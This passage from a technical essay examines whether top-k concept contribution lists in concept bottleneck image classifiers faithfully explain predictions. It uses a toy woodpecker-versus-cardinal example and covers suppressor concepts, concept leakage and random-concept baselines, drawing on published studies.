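To detect leakage, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed a model's top contributing concepts and measured how fast its performance dropped. Srivastava and colleagues argue that controlling NEC also controls this measure, because performance reaches its minimum once all the contributing concepts have been removed. A model with five concepts per class reaches that minimum after fewer removals than one with 30. A fast drop may therefore reflect a sparse head more than a good ranking of concepts.

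### Pruning a whole head

Srivastava and colleagues also ran a test on a large scale, to find out whether five concepts fully explain a model's decisions. They took heads for the 200 bird species in CUB, kept only the five largest weights for each class, and set the others to zero. They then counted how many predictions changed:

| Model | Predictions that changed |
|---|---:|
| VLG-CBM (trained with NEC = 5) | 0.12% |
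| Label-free model | 49.21% |
| LaBo | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | 98.34% |

They conclude that a top-5 list doesn't faithfully explain all of a model's decisions unless training has limited the NEC. The result for LM4CV is close to the worst possible, since a pruned head that picked at random among 200 species would have changed 99.5 per cent of the predictions.

But this experiment tests top-k lists only indirectly, because it keeps the largest weights per class, while a list shows the largest contributions on one photograph. For the photograph of the bird on a trunk that fills the frame, "tree trunk" would be at or near the top of the list, but pruning by weight would delete it first. The pruned head also uses different concepts for different classes. With two weights per class, the toy model would keep the wings and the red head for woodpecker, but the red head and the crest for cardinal. Someone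 reading a list for woodpecker would have no reason to treat the two logits differently.

The percentages could therefore be too high or too low for lists made separately for each photograph. The five largest contributions always cover at least as much of the predicted class's logit as the five largest weights do, which suggests that such lists would do somewhat better. But the decision also depends on the rival classes' logits, and the toy keep test failed with the largest contribution. An experiment that kept the top five contributions on every image would settle this.

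The comparison between models isn't quite even either. VLG-CBM averaged five nonzero weights per class before pruning, so there was almost nothing to remove and a result near zero was inevitable. The label-free model lost about five sixths of its nonzero weights, and the rest weren't adjusted afterward. The test also counts changed predictions whether or not the original ones were correct, so it can't show how much pruning reduced accuracy.

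Still, the 49 per cent figure is hard to dismiss. The label-free model's sparse head was meant to make its decisions readable, yet keeping only the five main concepts for each class changed about half of those decisions.

### Sets of concepts that guarantee a prediction

Setting the unlisted concepts to their means is a mild test, because the mean is only one of the values they could have. A stricter test requires the prediction to stay the same whatever scores those concepts take. Researchers on formal explanations call a minimal set of concepts that passes this test a PI-explanation or an abductive explanation. Minimal means that removing any concept would make the set insufficient, so a smaller set with different members might still exist.

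For a linear head with two classes, finding such a set takes only a few steps. Suppose every standardised score in the toy model can range from −3 to 3. For each concept, take the lowest contribution to the margin that it could make, and work out how far the margin would fall if that happened:

| Concept | Contribution to the margin | Lowest possible | Possible fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red head | −0.50 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
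| Tree trunk | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| Long straight bill | 0.44 | −3.30 | 3.74 |
| NOT crest | 0.75 | −4.50 | 5.25 |
| Black-and-white wings | 1.12 | −4.20 | 5.32 |

The margin is 2.01. With the other three scores fixed, the red head and the tree trunk could together lower it only to 1.11, which wouldn't change the prediction. Any one of the other three could overturn the prediction alone, so the wings, the missing crest and the bill are the only minimal sufficient set. The top-3 list (red head, wings and missing crest) covers 88 per cent of the logit but doesn't guarantee the prediction, because an unusually low score for the bill would change it to cardinal.

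Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*. Earlier exact methods for naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent when combining their evidence, could take exponential time and memory. Marques-Silva and colleagues showed that finding one minimal set takes log-linear time, roughly as long as sorting the features, for naive Bayes and other linear classifiers. They can also list all minimal sets, with at most polynomial time between one and the next.

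These sets take little compute to find, but they may be too long to read. In an ImageNet model, the guarantee has to hold against 999 other classes, each with about 30 concepts of its own. Any of those classes could outscore the predicted one if enough of its concepts rose to their maximum together, so the set may have to fix many concepts that the photograph doesn't show. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) calls explanation size one of the most visible limitations of formal approaches.

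That paper works on a weaker requirement, in which the prediction only has to survive with high enough probability. It gives efficient methods for decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. To see what this does in the toy model, suppose that the scores of the concepts outside the set vary independently and follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Concepts with fixed scores | Coverage of the woodpecker logit | Chance that the prediction stays woodpecker |
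|---|---:|---:|
| Red head | 58% | 42% |
| Red head, wings | 80% | 63% |
| Red head, wings, NOT crest | 88% | 89% |
| Wings, NOT crest | 30% | 95% |
| Wings, NOT crest, bill | 36% | over 99% |

Coverage is a poor guide to how secure the prediction is. Dropping the red head from the top-3 list cuts the list's coverage from 88 to 30 per cent but makes the prediction more secure, because the list no longer fixes a concept that favours the cardinal.

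These chances depend on the assumption that concepts vary independently, which real concepts don't. For example, a photograph with a very low score for "long straight bill" and a very high one for "tree trunk" may be rare or impossible. The strict version is affected more because it protects against every combination of scores, including ones that no photograph would produce, so its sets are longer than realistic images require.

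### Changing one concept

The easiest test is to change a single score and look at the new prediction. Setting a concept to its mean flips the decision only if the concept's contribution to the margin over some rival is larger than the margin itself. Both cases described earlier meet this condition. Removing "a hat" changed the prediction in Oikarinen and colleagues' example from poke bonnet to strainer, and removing "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" corrected the skin lesion misdiagnosis in De Santis and colleagues' example.

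In both cases, the test shows that the model would have decided differently without that concept, with everything else unchanged. Ranking first in the list doesn't show this. The red head ranks first in the woodpecker list but fails the test, as would any concept that supports the two leading classes equally.

A failed test is harder to interpret, because replacing a score with its mean doesn't test the opposite of what the photograph shows. Setting the crest score to 0 lowers the woodpecker's margin by only 0.75, and the prediction doesn't change. With the earlier yes-or-no detector, a fifth of the training photographs show a crest, so a standardised score of 0 corresponds to a fifth of a crest, a value the detector never gives. A bird with a crest scores 2.0. Adding a crest would therefore raise the score from −0.5 to 2.0 and lower the margin by 3.75, and the model would predict cardinal.

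When a concept's score is wrongly high, like the hat score for a picture of a strainer, zero is a more natural choice. Few ImageNet photographs show hats, so the score for an image without one is probably only a little below the mean. For a missing concept, the score of a typical image that shows it makes more sense, and for a concept that most photographs show, the score of a typical image without it does.

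The hat and the skin lesion are also examples the researchers chose, and both are wrong predictions. A wrong prediction may well be easier to flip than a correct one, because it often depends on one faulty score. De Santis and colleagues write that the top four or five concepts largely explain the lesion decision, and changing one of those was enough to reverse it. When several concepts support a correct prediction, as in the woodpecker example, changing any one of them can leave the answer the same, even though changing three together would reverse it.

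## Does the ranking survive overlapping concepts and retraining?

In the worked example, the red head ranks first partly because a single concept carries all the evidence about head colour. Suppose the vocabulary also contained "a crimson crown" and "red feathers on the head", and that all three concepts had identical scores. The head could then divide the woodpecker weight of 0.8 equally among them:

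| Concept | Score | Weight for woodpecker | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black-and-white wings | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Red head | 2.5 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Crimson crown | 2.5 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Red feathers on the head | 2.5 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| NOT crest | −0.5 | −0.60 | 0.30 |

The three red concepts still contribute 2.00 in total. If the cardinal weight is split the same way, both logits stay the same on every photograph. But the wings now rank first, and the missing crest falls from third to fifth, so a top-3 list would no longer show it.

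Overlapping concepts split credit in real models too. In the unfiltered CIFAR-10 model described earlier, "cars", "car" and "a car" had the three largest weights for "automobile". The label-free model's list for the brightly coloured songbird included "NOT white and black coloration" (1.66) and "NOT a black and white color scheme" (1.01), which mean much the same thing. Together they contribute 2.67, well above the top entry's 1.77.

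### What the elastic net does with duplicates

The L1 part of the elastic net penalty is the same however identical concepts share a weight, because the absolute weights still sum to 0.8. The L2 part is smallest when they share it equally. The squared weights sum to 0.64 if one concept has the whole weight, but only to 0.21 if three concepts share it equally. Even a tiny L2 part therefore makes exact duplicates share the weight equally.

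Near-duplicates behave differently. If two concepts both have positive weights for class c, the following holds at the optimum:

w(c,1) − w(c,2) = average of [(y(c) − p(c)) × (s(1) − s(2))] / (λ × (1 − α))

Here y(c) is 1 for training images of class c and 0 for all others, p(c) is the model's probability for the class, and the average is over the training images. The numerator measures how much more closely the first concept's scores match the remaining errors. With α = 0.99, as in the label-free model, the denominator is a hundredth of λ, so a numerator of just 0.008 × λ makes the weights differ by 0.8. That is enough to give one concept all the weight and the other none.

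Identical concepts share the credit, but when two concepts differ slightly, one may get all of it. Which one does can depend on minor details of the training images. A reader who sees "crimson crown: 2.00" and no mention of a red head might wrongly conclude that the model distinguishes between the two.

### Filtering and grouping

Oikarinen and colleagues try to remove duplicates before training. They compare concept names using two text encoders and drop any concept whose similarity to one already in the set is above 0.9. For CIFAR-10 this removed ten concepts, including "a street" (too close to "a road") and "the ocean" (too close to "the sea"). When they turned the filter off for ImageNet, the vocabulary grew from 4,380 concepts to 6,515, and they couldn't make the head sparse enough. Accuracy also fell from 71.89 to 70.90 per cent. They think the solver may have found a worse solution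 with so many concepts.

The filter can remove useful distinctions. It dropped both "a large boxy body" and "a large, muscular body" for being too close to "a large body", although the first would suit a truck and the second a horse. It can also miss overlaps because it compares concepts' names, not their scores. The five highest-scoring concepts for the misclassified hamper included two about baskets and two about rope.

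Grouping overlapping concepts fixes the list without changing the model. Contributions add up, so a chart can show one bar for all the red-head concepts, and its length will be exactly 2.00 however the linear head divides the weight among them. But the groups are hard to choose. Putting "red head" and "black-and-white wings" under "plumage" would give a bar of 2.72 and hide that the two concepts point to different classes. Grouping concepts with correlated scores would catch overlaps that the names don't reveal, but it could also merge concepts with opposite effects.

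### Suppressor concepts

Overlap can also give a large contribution to a concept that has no association with the class. Take a new two-concept model that separates woodpeckers from other birds. Its "red head" detector responds to the colour of the head, but also to warm light, which makes everything look redder. Its "evening light" detector responds to the light alone:

score for red head = signal + light

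score for evening light = light

The signal is 1 for woodpeckers and −1 for other birds, and the two groups are equally common. The light averages zero and is unrelated to the species. With weights of 1 and −1, the light cancels and the logit equals the signal, so the model is always right. These are its contributions for two photographs of the same woodpecker:

| Photograph | Light | Contribution of red head | Contribution of evening light | Logit |
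|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At sunset | 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| On a grey day | −3 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

The light carries no information about the species, and the logit is the same in both photographs. Yet the first chart seems to show that evening light is evidence against a woodpecker. The second puts "NOT evening light" at the top and lists "NOT red head" as evidence against the correct answer, although the bird's head is just as red as in the first photograph.

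Statisticians call a variable like "evening light" a suppressor, meaning that it improves predictions without being predictive on its own. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same arithmetic for brain recordings, where one channel contains a brain signal plus a heartbeat and another contains only the heartbeat. In a second example, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the other has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear combination reaches 0.92, which requires giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

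That factor of two depends on the units. With the example's variances, standardising both channels would reduce the suppressor's weight to about 0.43 times the other channel's weight. Standardising the scores therefore makes the head less misleading here, but a suppressor can still make the largest contribution to a single decision, as in the grey-day photograph.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyzed how popular explainers treat two features, one informative and one a suppressor. Both the independent and conditional versions of SHAP give the suppressor credit whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. The independent version matches a concept's contribution, so contribution charts have the same problem. Wilming and colleagues add that keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't generally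 fix it, because a suppressor can rank highly.

Removal tests don't identify a suppressor either. If we set "evening light" to its mean in the grey-day photograph, the logit falls from 1 to −2 and the model no longer predicts woodpecker. The concept passes the test because the prediction depends on it to correct the other score.

### Converting weights into patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into an "activation pattern", which shows how strongly each input reflects the model's output. For a single logit, this means computing the covariance between each concept score and the logit over the training data. In the two-concept model, the covariance is 1 for "red head" and 0 for the suppressor, "evening light".

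They tested the conversion on 100 artificial datasets with 64 channels each, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The weights of an unregularised classifier correlated at 0.44 with the true pattern. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and an L2 penalty to 0.76, but the classifiers still gave large weights to an area with no signal. The converted patterns reached at least 0.96. In this test, sparsity therefore made the weights somewhat easier to interpret but did not remove the suppressors.

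A pattern has the opposite weakness: it can highlight a concept that has zero weight in the head. The covariance between "tree trunk" and the cardinal logit is 0.40, for example, solely because we assumed earlier that "tree trunk" has a correlation of 0.4 with "red head". The pattern correctly shows that photographs with tree trunks tend to have higher cardinal logits, but changing the trunk score wouldn't change the logit. Patterns also describe the whole dataset, so they can't replace a list of contributions for one photograph.

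### Is a suppressor's contribution wrong?

"Evening light" did subtract 3 from the logit at sunset, so a list of contributions should include it. That entry correctly describes the model's computation, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that woodpeckers are less common in evening light. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates two meanings of importance, influence on the model's decision and a statistical relation to the target, and argues that only features with a statistical relation to the target should count as important.

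That requirement seems too strict for someone debugging the head, who needs to see every term in the sum. It makes more sense for someone deciding whether the model's reasons are good. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give the example of a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model might be using the attribute to predict job performance, or subtracting its influence from other variables. An auditor can't tell which from the weight, and the two cases call for different responses. Haufe and colleagues argue that this limitation applies even to linear and sparse models, which many people consider interpretable by design, because interpreting their weights requires knowing how the data arose.

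A concept list can be checked by comparing each concept's contribution with that concept's own association with the class in the training data. A large contribution from a concept with little or no association suggests suppression. It is unclear how often suppression occurs in concept bottleneck models, because the evidence above comes mainly from brain recordings and artificial data. According to Haufe and colleagues, lighting, weather and objects that hide part of the subject are likely suppressors in photographs.

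### Retraining with a new set of concepts

GPT-3's answers vary from run to run, so the label-free method can produce a different set of concepts each time. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this by generating the ImageNet concepts again and training a new model. The new model had 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523, and its accuracy was 71.89 per cent. With the original set, accuracy averaged 71.95 per cent over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, so the difference is about what retraining alone might produce.

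The explanations changed more. Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two models' charts for two random images and found that the concepts and their weights could be "pretty different", though all were relevant. For one image, "wipes" and "toiletries" were important in both models but made different contributions. Some of these differences are unavoidable, because a concept missing from the new vocabulary can't appear in the new list. Changes to shared concepts are more informative. A concept's weight depends on which other concepts are available, so adding or removing a near-synonym can change its contribution even if its own score stays the same.

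Two images are too few to show how much a typical list would change. The three training runs don't show this either, because the researchers reported only how much accuracy varied, not how much the rankings did.

Retraining can change a list even with a fixed vocabulary, but the final layer is an unlikely source of the change. For given concept scores and λ, the elastic net has only one best set of weights, so a solver that runs to completion should reach the same head from any starting point. The concept layer has no such guarantee. In the label-free model, it starts from random weights, so retraining can produce slightly different scores. The near-duplicate formula shows that this can be enough to move a whole weight from one concept to another.

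### Equally accurate models with different explanations

The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different but equally good models for the same data. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) describes a Rashomon set as the models trained on the same data that perform about equally well, with a tolerance ε that sets how much worse than the best a model may be. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes an arbitrary member of the set, and that another training run could have produced an equally valid model that works differently inside.

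Retraining with new random seeds may not reveal how different these models can be. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that injected randomness often leads to similar representations, and that varying only the linear layer explores a small part of the possible models. Getting the same top-k list from several seeds is some evidence that the training procedure is stable, but a different procedure could still produce an equally accurate model with a different list.

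*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial task with a known rule, so we can check which explanation is closer to the truth. Models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types using concepts such as foot shape and whether the robot has knees. The rule gives knees a negative weight. The researchers trained one model freely and forced another to give knees a weight of at least zero, which set it to exactly zero. Training accuracy was 93.0 per cent for the first and 91.5 per cent for the second, so a standard accuracy check would probably accept either. But because the second model gives knees zero weight, they can never appear in its lists of concept contributions, while they can appear in the first model's.

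The difference mattered once people could correct the concept scores. The knee detector was no better than chance, so the second model, which ignored knees, was more accurate on new robots before any corrections. Correcting every concept raised the first model's accuracy by about 8 percentage points and the second's by only 1 to 2, which left the first ahead. Two models can therefore have similar accuracy without being interchangeable for someone who plans to use their concepts.

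Fixing the concept vocabulary in advance removes one source of variation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does this for language models and also trains them to share a definition of what it means for a concept to be absent, so that attributions from different runs have the same baseline. This makes lists from two such models easier to compare, but the lists can still disagree because the parameters differ between runs.

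### How close is the ranking?

Small changes are more likely to reorder a list when its entries are close together. In the worked example, the red head's weight would have to fall from 0.8 to below 0.29 before the wings overtook it. The crest's weight would only have to shrink from −0.6 to −0.4 to tie with the bill for third place. The bill and the tree trunk are already tied, so almost any retraining would put one ahead of the other.

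Builders can measure how stable the ranking is by retraining the model several times and recording how often each concept makes the list for a given photograph. In brain research, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* similarly averages activation patterns over 40 splits of the data. An average over several concept models would be steadier than any single list, but it wouldn't add up to the logit of the model that made the decision. Showing that model's own contributions, each with its range across the other runs, would be more useful.

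## Do the concept scores mean what their names say?

So far, the concept scores have been taken as given. The contributions add up exactly, but the chart doesn't show that a score of 2.5 on "red head" measures how red a head is.

A score can fail to match its name in several ways:

| Fault | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong score | The score doesn't fit this image | A black-headed bird scores 2.5 on "red head" |
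| Proxy | The score follows something that usually accompanies the concept | Any bird on a tree trunk scores high on "long straight bill", even if a leaf hides its bill |
| Leakage | The score carries information about the class that the name doesn't cover | Woodpeckers' red heads always score 2.5 and cardinals' red heads always score 3.0 |

The faults overlap, since a proxy produces wrong scores on unusual images. Leakage is the hardest to notice because it can occur even when every score is correct as a yes-or-no answer.

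### How accurate are the scores?

De Santis and colleagues checked concept scores with ROC-AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 50 per cent. On CUB, their model averaged 90.04 per cent across its concepts. A modified version of VLG-CBM, which looks for every concept in every image, averaged 62.03 per cent, and the worst tenth of its concepts averaged 45.60 per cent.

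The two figures aren't directly comparable, because each model was tested on different concepts, with different machine-made labels. GPT-4.1 produced the labels for De Santis and colleagues' model, and Grounding DINO, an object detector, produced those for VLG-CBM. A high figure therefore shows that a concept layer can reproduce the machine's labels, which may themselves be wrong, as De Santis and colleagues also note.

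The labellers make many mistakes, at least when compared with CUB's human labels. GPT-4.1 agreed with those labels 69.46 per cent of the time when it saw 25 images at once, which is how De Santis and colleagues used it. Showing it one image at a time raised agreement to 74.00 per cent, but would have increased the cost of labelling ImageNet from about $370 to $9,250. Srivastava and colleagues found that Grounding DINO detected about 97 per cent of the concepts that were present, but on average only 72 per cent of its "present" labels were correct.

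The human labels are also an unreliable standard. A single non-expert crowd worker judged each attribute, and some attributes, such as red and rufous bellies, are hard to tell apart. Skirzyński and colleagues list noisy, missing and subjective labels among CUB's problems, yet 72 of the 123 papers in their survey of concept bottleneck models used the dataset.

People can also judge directly whether a name fits. In a crowd study of the label-free model, raters gave its concept neurons an average of 3.91 out of 5, modestly above the 3.65 for the comparison. Another common check is to look at the images that score highest for a concept, as Srivastava and colleagues do with the top five. This can expose a bad name, but it gives little evidence about moderate scores, such as the 0.8 for the wings in the worked example.

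Class accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these checks. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-source labeller, the ROC-AUC of the concept scores on CUB fell from 90.04 to 74.49 per cent, but class accuracy, averaged over six levels of sparsity, fell only from 74.18 to 74.02 per cent. On ImageNet, the same average fell by about 5 points. The researchers suggest that CUB may be more prone to leakage because separating its classes may take much less information.

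### Scores that follow the context

Many models in this field get their concept scores from CLIP, directly or through training. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether CLIP's similarity to a phrase depends on what is in the image. They chose a part that is strongly linked to one class, such as a beak or a tail, and compared images of that class with and without the part. They also included images of a second class that lacks the part. These were the average scores:

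| Dataset | Same class, part present | Same class, part absent | Other class, part absent | Failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |

The failure rate is how often a set of images without the part got a higher average score than the set with it. On CUB, removing the part barely changed the score, while changing the class lowered it by 2.88. CLIP's score for a bird's part therefore mostly measured whether the bird belonged to a class that usually has that part.

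This makes an explanation circular. Suppose "long straight bill" scores high because the bird looks like a woodpecker, and the chart then lists the bill as a reason for predicting woodpecker. The contribution is correct, but the reader learns only that the bird looks like a woodpecker. The label-free model learns to reproduce CLIP's similarities, so it probably inherits some of this problem, although Kazmierczak and colleagues measured it in CLIP itself.

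Labels from an object detector should tie a concept more closely to part of the image, but the background can still influence the score. Srivastava and colleagues tested VLG-CBM on Waterbirds, which places birds from CUB on new backgrounds. VLG-CBM's accuracy fell from 75.79 to 69.83 per cent, and an ordinary network's fell from 76.70 to the same 69.83 per cent. They reasonably take this as evidence that the bottleneck generalises as well as the ordinary network does. But if the scores for heads, wings and bills depended only on the bird, a new background shouldn't lower accuracy. The image editing may have caused some of the loss, but the scores probably also respond to the background.

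### Measuring leakage

In the leakage example, every woodpecker scores 2.5 on "red head" and every cardinal scores 3.0. All the birds have red heads, so a yes-or-no version of the concept would be correct for every bird but couldn't separate the species. With the scores, the linear head can separate them perfectly by giving cardinal a larger weight for "red head" and using the biases to put the boundary at 2.75. The chart would then show "red head" as what distinguishes the species, even though both have red heads.

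Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn this idea into a measure. They use mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

concept-task leakage(k) = max(0, [I(score on k; class) − I(true label for k; class)] / H(class))

I is mutual information and H(class) is the initial uncertainty about the class, which is 1 bit for two equally common species. The true label for "red head" is always "yes", so it provides 0 bits about the species, while the score provides the full 1 bit. The leakage is therefore 1, the highest possible value, even though the detector is always correct. A second measure uses the same comparison to test whether one concept's score carries extra information about another concept.

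To show why concept accuracy can't replace these measures, Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with almost identical accuracy. They replaced each model's concept scores with the true labels and compared its class accuracy with that of a head trained on true labels from the start:

| Artificial dataset | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Shortfall with true concept labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
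| 3dshapes, model A | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3dshapes, model B | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |
| dSprites, model A | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites, model B | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |

The two 3dshapes models were trained the same way, except that concept labels counted a tenth as much for model B. Both recognise every concept, but model B's head depends on information in the scores that the true labels don't contain. The leakage measures correctly ranked the models in each pair. Across a larger set of models trained on CUB, concept-task leakage had a 0.72 correlation with this shortfall, compared with 0.44 for an earlier measure.

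Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when training gave concept labels little weight, and when the head received logits instead of probabilities, because logits can carry more extra information. A missing concept can also cause leakage. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept describes, so training may lead the model to encode signs of spread in the grade score. A doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

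The measures require true concept labels, which label-free models don't have. Skirzyński and colleagues (2026) use a test that doesn't need them. They round a model's concept scores to its own yes-or-no answers and give those to the head. Rounding doesn't change any of those answers, so a large fall in accuracy means the head was using the exact size of the scores.

They tried this on their robot-sorting task. With concepts labelled by CLIP, the label-free model was 71.9 per cent accurate, but correcting every concept lowered this to 53.6 per cent, little better than guessing between two types. Rounding the model's own concept scores caused a similar fall. The standard model, trained on the correct concepts and labels, instead gained about 8 percentage points from correction. They saw the same kind of fall on two real datasets.

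The rounding test doesn't measure leakage alone, because rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty. A crest probability of 0.55 should count for less than one of 0.99, but rounding turns both into "yes". However, correct labels also hurt the model, which makes lost uncertainty a less likely explanation for the test result.

### Why random concepts can work

Most of the models described here train the concept layer first and the head afterwards, so training the head can't change the concept scores. Leakage still occurs because the backbone's features already contain information about the class, and the concept layer passes some of it on. Srivastava and colleagues prove that this can happen even with an untrained concept layer.

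Suppose the backbone produces d features, and an ordinary linear classifier computes a class's logit from them with a weight vector w. Now put a layer of k random concepts in between, each one a projection of the features onto a random direction, and fit the best linear head on top. The average squared difference between the new logit and the original is at most:

v × (1 − k/d) × |w|²

Here v is the largest variance of the features in any direction, and |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. The average is over random choices of the concept layer. The bound decreases linearly with k and reaches zero at k = d. With 512 features, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 remove the error.

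The proof uses the fact that the head can only build weight vectors by combining the k random directions, so it can match only the part of w that lies in their span. On average, this span captures a fraction k/d of the squared length of w and misses the remaining 1 − k/d. The resulting error is at most the squared length of the missing part times the largest variance. With d random directions, the span is almost certainly the whole feature space, so no part of w is missing.

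The label-free ImageNet model has more than twice as many concepts as its backbone has features. A dense head on that many random directions could reproduce the ordinary classifier's logits exactly. High accuracy from a dense head is therefore not evidence that the concept names are right.

The theorem puts no limit on the number of nonzero weights, and Srivastava and colleagues argue that a sparse head controls the problem. They compared random concept layers with trained ones at an average of five nonzero weights per class (NEC = 5):

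| Dataset and backbone | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CUB, network trained on CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |

The last two rows support their argument, because random concepts do much worse than VLG-CBM there, but the first row does not. With about five meaningless projections per species, the head in that row identified 68.91 per cent of the birds, 15 points better than the label-free model and only 8 points below the ordinary network. The backbone in that row had already learned to separate the 200 species, so random mixtures of its features probably separate them fairly well too. CLIP had no such training on CUB, which would explain why random concepts did so badly with it.

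On this dataset, a model can reach nearly 70 per cent accuracy with short explanations and no meaningful concepts, so that level of accuracy with short explanations isn't evidence that a model's concepts are meaningful. This doesn't show that the label-free model's concepts are worse than noise, because the random layer had 512 directions to choose from, while the label-free model had only about 210 concepts. The names may also describe their scores reasonably well even if the scores don't help much with the classification.

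### A model that explains birds with "bird pizza"

VLG-CBM beats the random layer, but De Santis and colleagues (2026) found that its accuracy doesn't depend on the concept names either. They replaced every name in its CUB vocabulary with "bird" followed by a random dictionary word, as in "bird pizza". The prefix made Grounding DINO more likely to find a match in the image. They then ran the original training code with no other changes.

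The model was nearly as accurate as the ordinary network and had an NCC of about 1.5, meaning that one or two concepts typically covered 95 per cent of the absolute contributions to a class. Using the real names gave much the same result. The model could therefore identify a bird correctly while giving a short, almost complete list of meaningless reasons.

The cause is the labelling procedure described earlier, in which the detector is run for a concept only on images of the classes assigned to that concept. If "bird pizza" is assigned to the woodpecker class, the concept layer can predict the labels for that concept by recognising woodpeckers, and the head then needs only one large weight, from "bird pizza" to woodpecker.

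De Santis and colleagues fixed the procedure by having the detector look for every concept in every image. This lowered accuracy at NCC = 5 to 69.12 per cent, about 7.5 points below the ordinary network. It also takes far more computing. They estimate that ImageNet would take about 300 GPU-days, so they didn't run the procedure on it.

After the repair, real names did slightly better than random words when explanations were short. De Santis and colleagues' own model showed a clearer advantage for real names at an NCC of 3 to 5, but it disappeared at 10 or more. They acknowledge that random words still score far above chance even with short explanations. The accuracy gain from real names over random words is much better evidence of meaning than total accuracy.

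The repaired model's explanations can look strange. It correctly classified the photograph of a great grey shrike, and the largest contributions to that prediction were "NOT red shoulders" (1.80), "NOT stocky body" (1.35) and "NOT large black spider" (0.88). They may be closer to how the model works than the original model's tidy lists, but they are of little use for recognising a shrike.

### Tracing a score back to the image

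One response is to show which part of the image produced a score. Kazmierczak and colleagues do this for CLIP with a method called CHILI. CLIP's image encoder splits a picture into patches and processes them with many small units called attention heads. Its similarity score is a sum with one term for each patch and attention head, plus a remainder. CHILI separates the object's contribution to this sum from the context's and keeps only the object's. For "long straight bill", the trunk under the bird should count for much less. Kazmierczak and colleagues report that concept bottleneck models can use the corrected scores with only a limited loss of accuracy.

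In FaCT, a network by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, the concept contributions add up exactly to the logit. The encoder that computes the concepts has no bias terms either, so each concept's activation is also an exact sum of contributions from the pixels. A reader can trace a school bus prediction from the logit to a "wheel" concept, and from there to the pixels that activated it. In most concept bottleneck models, the heatmaps linking concepts to pixels are only approximate.

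A heatmap can show that a concept score relies on a proxy. If "red head" gets most of its score from the leaves, the name is clearly wrong for that photograph. But a heatmap centred on the head doesn't prove that the name is right. The score could be measuring the head's colour, its shape or the pattern around the eye. The heatmap also can't rule out leakage, because woodpeckers could score 2.5 and cardinals 3.0 with both heatmaps centred on their red heads.

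FaCT's concepts have no names, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues test whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. They use DINOv2, a separate vision network, to describe the pixels that activate the concept in each image, and measure how similar those descriptions are. They then subtract the similarity that a concept with random heatmaps would get. This avoids relying on human labels, which in their examples miss real concepts such as a ship's mast or the blaze on a dog's face. But the test only measures consistency, so a concept that always responded to tree bark would do well even if its label were "black-and-white wings".

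De Santis and colleagues write that there is still no systematic way to check whether a model has learned its concepts as intended. A more direct test would be to change only the named feature. Recolouring the woodpecker's head black should lower "red head" sharply and leave "black-and-white wings" almost unchanged, and recolouring a cardinal's head black should bring its "red head" score down to the same level. Such edits are hard to make cleanly in photographs but easy in the robot benchmark built by Skirzyński and colleagues, where a program draws each robot from a list of parts and can produce the same robot with and without knees.

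## What do people learn from a top-k list?

A reader might find a list of contributions reasonable, use it to predict what the model will do, notice a mistake by the model, or work out what would change the decision. A list can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For the woodpecker photograph, "red head, black-and-white wings, long straight bill" sounds reasonable, and a bird guide might give the same features. But a reader would probably not guess from it that the model would be more confident if the head were less red.

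### Which explanation seems more reasonable?

Oikarinen and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, to compare two explanations of the same correct prediction, choose the more reasonable one and give their reasons. Each explanation listed five concept names, with no bars or numbers, and included only concepts with a positive score and a positive weight.

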